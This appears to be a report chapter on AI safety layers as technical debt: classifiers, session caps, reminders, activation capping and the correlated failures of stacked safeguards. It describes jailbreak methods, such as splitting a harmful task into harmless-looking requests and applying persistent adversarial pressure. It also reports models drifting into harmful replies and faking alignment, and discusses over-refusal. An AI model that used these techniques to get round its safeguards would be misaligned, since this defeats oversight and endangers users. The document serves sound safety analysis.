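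In June, Anthropic responded to a report of one bypass by training a classifier to block that behaviour, which increased false refusals. In August, it went back to the list that defined the boundary and rebuilt the layer from there, and false refusals fell. Neither change removed Fable 5's dangerous knowledge, so both classifiers remain behavioural patches. But the August rewrite did fix the root cause of the weaker answers to harmless biology questions, which was that the original boundary was too broad. It is also a good example of sensible debt, because Anthropic knowingly took a crude shortcut, explained it publicly and fixed much of it in about two months.

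Anthropic did not report the new classifier's miss rate, the share of harmful requests it fails to block. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content. A developer can cut false refusals by building a classifier that discriminates better or by raising the threshold on the old one. Suppose the launch classifier blocked 1,000 harmless requests and 99 out of 100 harmful ones, and its successor blocks 150 harmless requests. The successor is clearly better if it still catches 99 harmful requests, but if it catches 90, Anthropic has traded some safety for convenience. The 85% drop in false refusals can't establish that the classifier improved, though the work Anthropic describes makes real improvement likely.

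Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from 1 September, reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code after the next change to the cybersecurity classifiers. Part of this drop came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure, because interventions fall when a developer allows something it used to forbid, even if the classifier makes just as many mistakes. The new rule also permits much of what the Amazon report had described, at least where the user has the source code. The June patch was therefore partly meant to block uses that Anthropic allowed about two months later.

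Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) reports misses as well as false alarms. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, and an automated attacker found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5. A perfect score can't reveal small losses in coverage, but outside testers also had little success breaking the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. A more accurate classifier wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because Anthropic's policy allows each of those requests.

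Developers had been complaining about the false refusals. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to depend less on Claude. Some of the problems remain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2, warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. In the Claude apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

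The same help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, although the biology classifier had been the broadest at launch. That rate depends on what counts as a false positive. When a drug researcher asks a legitimate question about toxicology and gets the weaker model, Anthropic counts the block as correct because it intends to block dual-use research, but for the researcher it is still a false refusal.

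### Deciding which jailbreaks need a patch

The June suspension showed that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

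- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational, however famous the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum severity level. Assessors can raise that level, for example when there is no quick fix or when several findings are worse together, but they can't lower it. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for findings in the most severe class.

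A widely shared prompt that makes a model run a routine scan, which any free tool can do, would rate 0, and the developer could leave it alone. The Amazon finding would presumably also have rated 0, if Anthropic was right that every model it tested could do the same. A technique that helps experts attack many kinds of system, but is known to only one trusted tester, would score low on discoverability but high on gain and breadth, so it would be worth patching before anyone else finds it.

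Severity changes over time because it is measured by what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour rates 0. A patch can therefore keep causing false refusals after it is no longer needed, and a developer who recorded the original rating would know when to reconsider the patch. A drawback of this measure is that if several companies release models with the same weakness, each can cite the others as evidence that its own model adds little.

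The scale also doesn't account for the harmless requests a patch would block. A finding at level 2 might be worth patching if the patch blocks ten more harmless requests a day, but not if it blocks ten thousand. To decide, a developer would need to weigh the severity of the jailbreak against the rise in false refusals, which Anthropic has not published for the June patch.

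## Session caps and other limits on long conversations

Classifiers that check for dangerous requests or answers can miss failures that develop gradually. A chatbot can begin a conversation sensibly and, forty messages later, insult the user or encourage a delusion, although no reply looks much worse than the one before. The simplest patch is to stop the conversation before it gets that far. Developers have also tried repeating the model's instructions during the conversation, suggesting breaks to the user, and letting the model end a chat.

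### Why long conversations drift

The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from. A 1,000-token prompt is half of that text after 1,000 tokens of conversation and 2% of it after 49,000.

This share is only a rough guide, because models don't weigh all text equally. When a model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for the system prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that the weight on the system prompt decayed strongly as a dialogue went on. The paper suggested that this decay causes the drift, and proposed a way to boost the prompt's weight without retraining the model.

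*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a small example in which a user told a model to begin every reply with the letter r. The model complied in the first turn but not in the fourth or the tenth, by which time thousands of tokens of its own replies had accumulated after the instruction. A version that stored the instruction separately and supplied it with each new turn also failed in the fourth turn, but complied again in the tenth.

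The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) asked models to summarise about 100,000 tokens of documents in at most 300 words. They mostly kept to the limit when given all the documents in one message, but often exceeded it when the same documents were spread over ten messages. This may be because the model is then also continuing from its own earlier answers.

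### How much behaviour changes

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The simulated users asked everyday questions and set rules taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns. Across 11 models, accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user set three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user introduced them one at a time. When rules were introduced one at a time, accuracy fell by 40% even for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

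When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even after 40 turns, and then often fell faster than before. So the models could still follow a rule late in a conversation if they had received it recently. This is a disadvantage for behavioural patches in the system prompt, which are always the oldest text in the conversation.

Persistent pressure has a larger effect. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, gave three open models two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who would not give up, and a classifier judged every reply. Depending on the model and the request, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the fifty-first.

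A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, so length isn't clearly the cause here. Salmani and Lewis tried to separate the two by classifying the simulated user's messages as well. Those messages generally became safer while the replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the accumulated history caused some of the decline. However, they acknowledge that a message that looks innocent can still serve the original goal. A cleaner test would be to make the same request after fifty turns of harmless conversation.

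The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's character in the internal activity of three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its average activity in each role. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's activity when it answered as itself. This gave them a direction, and a reply's position along it measures how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

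Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved far from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect). In one conversation, a run of practical questions brought the model back. Models that had moved away were also more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, although the correlation was moderate and some of the non-assistant characters were harmless. In the worst example, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

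If this is right, the number of turns is a crude measure of risk. A session cap would interrupt a low-risk debugging session of a hundred turns but allow a short conversation with someone in distress to go badly wrong. The models in the study were not frontier models and did not reason before answering, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether drift continues indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level where it settled. If behaviour stops changing after 20 turns, a cap of 50 adds little. But other measures of behaviour were still declining when the tests ended, as Canaverde and colleagues found at 50 turns.

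### The Bing Chat caps

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Digital Trends (2023) called some of the replies "unhinged". Microsoft suspected that these problems arose because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected users' tone.

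Within days Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. At the end of each session the user had to clear the context and start again. The cap left the model unchanged, but it shortened the exposure and restored the prominence of the system prompt, which again made up most of the text in a new session. Microsoft justified the limits by noting that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures don't cover the users in between, whom the session cap affected most.

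Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limit five days after its previous post. It also said its internal testing would not typically have included such long and intricate sessions. More increases soon followed.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| Some days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
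| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The later figures come from Digital Trends, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). By late March the cap was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so from then on the cap could not have been preventing the original failure.

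In the meantime, Microsoft had also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones, added a counter under each reply showing how many turns remained, and adjusted behaviour that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial". When the company raised the limit to 10 turns, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi cited engineers' steady progress on the quality of the experience. The underlying problem may well have shrunk, but Microsoft's posts included no failure rates at any limit, and with so many changes at once, nobody outside the company could tell which had worked.

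### The same problem in ChatGPT

Two and a half years later, OpenAI described a more serious version of this failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

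OpenAI was describing a product with all its safety layers in place, including refusal training and classifiers that block answers. The classifiers sometimes missed content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, so a second layer did not always catch what the first one missed.

OpenAI's main response was to train the model further. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported in October that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce failures. This approach hardly inconveniences people who need long sessions, but it is a form of refusal training, and a later update could weaken it again.

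Starting a new chat creates a different danger because the new context lacks warning signs from earlier conversations. A user might talk about suicide in one chat, then open another and ask a question that would be harmless from anybody else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. In rare, high-risk cases, a separate model writes short factual notes on earlier conversations, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context from earlier in the same conversation.

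In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 40 safe responses in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about people in a crisis.

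### Reminding the model

A reminder restores the instructions without ending the conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of reminder on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD through 28 turns of conversation, and four models rated the symptoms in its behaviour on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the character had largely disappeared by the end.

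A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22 to 27%, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35 to 38%. The software showed the model each reminder for only one reply, then deleted it. When reminders came on a fixed schedule, scores hardly changed over four-turn stretches with a reminder and dropped by about 5 points over stretches without one. Sending reminders when drift appeared worked no better overall than sending them at fixed times.

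A more specific correction worked far better, slowing the decline by 87%. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then wrote a few sentences on what to adjust. This method is expensive because other models must assess every conversation as it goes along, and Leins and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Their test concerned an assigned character, not a safety rule, so the percentages may not carry over. Reminders are among the least restrictive measures for users, who can go on talking for as long as they like.

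Lu and colleagues tested a way of restoring the assistant's character from inside the model. They call it activation capping, though it limits the model's internal activity and has nothing to do with the length of a session. At selected layers, software replaces the activity *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the assistant direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1, *τ* is 5 and the position has slipped to 2, the software adds 3 units of *v*. If the position is 5 or more, nothing changes.

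This reduced harmful responses to a set of role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about suicide with the method applied, the model recognised the user's distress. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency to drift remains whenever it is off. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

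### Breaks and ended conversations

A break prompt lets the user decide whether to stop. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced one on 4 August 2025, a pop-up in long sessions that asks whether "this is a good time for a break" and has two buttons, one of which reads "Keep chatting". The prompt shortens exposure only if the user accepts, and it neither restores the instructions nor changes the model. People who need a long session lose a second or two, but someone who has come to depend on the chatbot is probably the least likely to stop.

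Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a tool that lets the models end chats in extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour. The company developed it mainly as a precaution in case AI systems have welfare that matters, and noted that it was also relevant to safeguards. The tool shortens exposure for a small number of users and does not affect other long sessions.

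The published system prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to give one warning before using the tool to end a conversation. Fable 5.1's prompt dropped that rule, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, its answer described stricter conditions from an unpublished block of instructions. Under those conditions, Claude should first try several times to redirect the conversation, then warn the user, and end the chat only if the abuse continues. A tool like this could stop the sort of pressure that Salmani and Lewis simulated, but it relies on the model to recognise the problem, and the model's judgement may already have drifted.

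### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, began with the mildest of these measures, a reminder shown to all users after an hour of chatting (TechRadar, *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*). In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks.

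According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", a concern that has little to do with drift. If the harm comes from the attachment itself, it would remain even if the model followed its instructions perfectly for a thousand turns. The daily limit only reduced teenagers' exposure, while the ban removed the kind of product in which the attachment forms, so for those users it comes close to fixing the root cause.

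It was also the most disruptive measure. SiliconANGLE estimated that it affected about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million people, most of whom had presumably come to no harm. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported a warning from a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, that losing access could itself put attached teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide. The company rolled out the change gradually, partly to reduce this risk. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also questioned how the company would verify ages, and a teenager who passes for an adult can still use the old product.

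### Testing a session cap

A cap can fully prevent misbehaviour while it is in force without changing the model's tendency to drift in long conversations. A model that only misbehaves after 15 turns will never do so in a product that stops at 5, but it will probably start again if the limit rises to 20. The removal test is therefore easy to run by lifting the cap in a copy of the product and holding long conversations with it. Microsoft in effect lifted its cap in public, but it was changing the product at the same time, so the outcome doesn't show what the cap had been preventing.

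Session caps do worse on the variation test than one might expect. A user can restore much of the earlier context by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The model can also start matching the user's tone in fewer than 15 turns, though a short session gives this fewer turns to build up.

Session caps do better on the succession test, because a limit of five turns works the same way on any model, whereas a frozen probe may fail after an update. But the right limit can change, and a developer who carries over the old one may be restricting users for a fault that the new model no longer has. The neighbour test reveals a less obvious problem, which is that clearing the context also deletes earlier signs of distress or bad intent that the model and the classifiers might have needed. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to fill this gap.

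The case for a cap is still strong in an emergency. Microsoft introduced one within days, while retraining a model and testing it in long conversations takes much longer. Users can't get around a cap by rewording their prompts. They can predict when they will reach it, unlike a classifier's mistakes, and the developer can undo it by changing one number. A cap also reduces the testing required, because a developer that allows only five turns per session doesn't have to test fifty-turn sessions.

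A session cap is a form of technical debt that takes almost no work to install but leaves most of the later burden to users. Someone with a 23-turn task under a 5-turn cap needs five sessions and has to explain the task again four times. A developer can reduce that burden by applying the cap only where the risk is high, for instance to companion characters and not to coding, but then it needs a reliable way to identify the kind of conversation.

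## Whether stacked layers miss the same attacks

Prompt rules, refusal training, classifiers and session caps all fail sometimes, so developers use several at once. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much this can reduce risk. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and that harm occurs only when all ten fail. But if all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the risk is 10%, the same as using only one of them.

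Real stacks fall somewhere between these extremes. Stacking helps to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs, and layers that look different can still fail on the same ones.

### The joint failure of two layers

Suppose one layer misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and another misses a share *p*₂. The share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation between their failures. This is just the definition of correlation rearranged. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the chance that both happen minus *p*₁*p*₂, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), gives *r*.

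Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), only 1% of attacks get past both. If *r* = 0.6, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.4%. This correlation reduces the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer stops from 90% to 36%.

When one layer is much better than the other, *r* can be low even if the worse layer misses every attack the better one misses. If the layers miss 1% and 10% of attacks, this complete overlap gives an *r* of about 0.30, the highest value possible at those rates.

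Layers can also fail on the same attacks without sharing a flaw. Suppose one attack in five is hard to recognise, and each layer misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. If their failures on the hard attacks are independent, a quarter of those get past both layers, which is 5% of all attacks, and the correlation *r* is 0.44. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the layers share a flaw, though 5% of attacks get through whether or not they do.

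### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that "missing the same attacks" can mean three different things. Suppose an attacker wants instructions for making a toxic gas, and the stack consists of a filter for odd-looking text and a classifier that judges meaning.

Shared vulnerability is high for a harmful request if the attacker can get the gas instructions past the filter with one prompt and past the classifier with another. Prompt-level failure, the quantity in the formula, requires a single prompt to get past both layers. The two can differ widely. The attacker might beat the filter with fluent prose that the classifier catches, and beat the classifier with garbled text that the filter blocks. Both layers are then vulnerable on the same request, although neither prompt gets past both.

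The stack's residual is what an attacker achieves against the whole working system. It can't be calculated from the other two, because the attacker can search for a prompt that beats every layer at once, and some layers change the prompt before it reaches later ones.

Attacking each layer separately and correlating the results measures only shared vulnerability, not whether the layers fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their paper wrongly described safeguards as failing on the same inputs when the inputs had been different.

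### An experiment on seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model deliberately, because nobody can compare the failures of safeguards that never fail. Their seven safeguards were:

- a filter for text that the model finds improbable
- a simpler statistical check for unusual tokens
- a guard model, which is a classifier that reads both the request and the answer
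- two probes, one reading an early layer of the model's network and one a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator, which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used an automated search that adapted to each safeguard in turn to look for ways to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They ran the whole search three times.

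They also ran the same attack three times with no safeguard present. The success of individual requests had an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. Because there were no layers that could miss the same attacks, this correlation came from the attack and from the requests, some of which are easier to get answered than others.

None of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Five pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026, while comparisons between unprotected runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Without this control, the correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between most safeguards would have looked like strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation among pairs that did not include the guard model.

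This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently. It also tells us little about good safeguards, because most of these blocked almost no attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, the improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none of them. The correlation between those two was therefore 1.000, but each had the same correlation with having no safeguard. The filters and probes blocked so little partly because their thresholds were set to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions. A developer willing to block more ordinary instructions might stop more attacks with them.

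The table shows the attack success rate with each safeguard in place and the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered. The second attack used another language model, which rewrote its own prompts, and had about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
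| Unusual-token check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and no other safeguard came close. Although the second attack was much weaker against everything else, it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still held in about 81% of attempts, but the same attack failed 78% of the time with no safeguard. The comparison is rough because the searches were separate, yet the guard seems to have contributed very little against the second attack. A developer who tested only the first attack would not have discovered this weakness.

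When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the complete stack with the first method, they succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to mean anything, so they also tested the other six safeguards without the guard. Attacks on this smaller stack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The predicted rate was 47%, the share of requests that had beaten all six separately, so stacking helped less than half as much as predicted. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

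The stack also refused more harmless prompts than predicted. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused with at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that had not been refused with any single safeguard, a sign that the layers were affecting one another. On OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

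Overlap between layers weakens security, but it also reduces the number of harmless prompts that the stack refuses. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, the predicted refusal rate would have been 81% instead of 60%. Layers that block different attacks are likely to refuse different harmless prompts too, and in a stack where any layer can block, users face all of those refusals.

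The models were small and old, so these percentages should not be applied to current products. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7B-Chat, also from 2023, which refuses much more readily. The attack succeeded so rarely on this model that agreement between unprotected runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504, which made it pointless to compare pairs against that baseline. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless prompt. The bare model already refused half of the matched harmless prompts. Measuring correlation requires failures to count, so this method works worst on safeguards that rarely fail, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about.

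### Newer models and different mechanisms

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested more recent models in a different role, checking AI agents' actions before they run. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a layer should block, such as deleting a production database. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written text patterns. The others were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, each acting as a judge. Every layer judged the same actions, so the results can be used directly in the formula.

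| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' failures had a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share missed by both and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of a layer. The text patterns and a judge together were worth about two.

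Pairing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither paper studied safety stacks, but if the pattern carries over, two better judges would each miss fewer attacks, and their remaining misses would overlap more.

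Text patterns don't depend on a language model, which probably explains why their misses differ from the judges'. But they help only where somebody has written suitable patterns. On a set of actions involving cloud services and databases, they missed 53%, so even if their failures were independent of a judge's, about half of what the judge missed would still get through. Adding patterns for cloud services lowered their overall miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, yet the new patterns caught nothing that had got past three judges, so a layer can score better when tested alone without improving the stack.

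Yang's result on the mixed pair is encouraging but not conclusive. The 1.3% is only 7 actions out of 560, and Yang reports no correlation, which doesn't prove independence. Nobody was trying to beat the layers, either. An attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

Developers can also look for variety among AI-based layers. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers that had learned from the same kind of examples. They found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

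### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai take the question beyond layers that screen requests, to techniques for making an AI system's behaviour safe in the first place. They consider seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's costs, such as weaker performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
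- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, such as training on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

The table counts how many of these conditions they think could defeat each technique.

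| Technique | Idea | Conditions | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People score the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model scores them using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
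| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks among weaker models, then train on the result | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions because all three train an already capable model on judgements of its work. They are all cheap, but a developer who uses all three gets much less protection than three independent methods would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only listed condition that clearly defeats both.

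This is a conceptual analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, so the counts reflect judgement rather than measured failures. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text suggests it may be prone to both. The table cannot be used to derive *r*, because some conditions are far more likely than others. It is more useful for spotting techniques that depend on the same assumption.

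They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from existing ones, even if it fails more often. The formula for two layers supports this. Suppose a developer already has a layer that misses 10% of attacks. Adding a second layer with the same miss rate, and a correlation of 0.6 between the two layers' misses, lets 6.4% of attacks past both. Adding an independent layer that misses 20% instead lets only 2% past both.

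### What a correlated layer is still worth

Correlation makes a second layer less useful, but as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a new layer helps whenever it blocks anything the existing one lets through. In the example with *r* = 0.6, the second layer still cuts successful attacks from 10% to 6.4%. But the developer might do better by spending the same effort on the first layer, since halving its miss rate would cut successful attacks to 5% and probably add fewer false refusals than a new layer.

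In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, against a fixed set of attacks. Two classifiers that screened the model's answers reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together. Multiplying the shares that each let through predicts a combined reduction of about 90%, but only roughly, because the figures are averages over several attacks. Adding a third classifier raised the reduction only to 86.7%, and a fourth to 87.6%.

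Luo and Han's most secure combination, which used six defences at three stages, cut attack success by 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini. It also refused about 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, although neither model refused any of them without it. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the defences. *STACK* (2026) found that a pipeline can stop every fixed attack in a test and still fail most of the time against an adaptive attack.

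One strong layer may provide most of the protection, as the guard model did against the first attack on Vicuna. The best reason to add another is that nobody knows which attack will come next. The refusal-encouraging prompt was useless against the first attack but cut the second's success rate from 22% to 7%, far lower than the guard did. Together, the guard and the prompt might therefore have protected against both attacks, though Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test that combination. It would also have refused many harmless requests, because the prompt on its own led the model to refuse 39% of them.

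## How one safety layer interferes with another

Wrongful blocks add up even when layers work independently. Five independent layers that each stop 2% of harmless requests will together stop 9.6%. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, estimates 7.8% for its seven layers and calls that rate unacceptable for a public service. One of its three remedies lets an alarm from a single layer raise a running risk score without triggering a refusal. With all three remedies, the estimate falls to about 2.6%. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the risk score may let through a harmful request that sets off only one layer.

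Such calculations also assume that each layer receives the same request it would have received without the others, but many layers change what they pass on. Suppose one layer rewrites questions in neutral language to remove manipulative wording, and a classifier then judges the result. A user asks which cleaning products must never be mixed, and the first layer changes this to a question about which cleaning products react to form toxic gas. The classifier blocks the rewritten question, although the user would have received an answer if either layer had been used alone.

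The order of these layers matters because they act one after another, whereas conflicting rules in a system prompt reach the model together. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their full stack refused harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused. They warn that results for one order don't carry over to another.

### Thirteen defences in 66 configurations

The most detailed evidence concerns AI agents that encounter hidden instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an e-mail. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, collected 13 defences. Nine of them mark, filter or rewrite the text the agent reads, one restricts the agent's tools, one checks each action it proposes, and two clean the text that tools return. They tested 66 configurations: the undefended agent, each defence alone, 27 pairs, 20 triples and 5 stacks of four. Including follow-up tests, they recorded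 26,222 runs.

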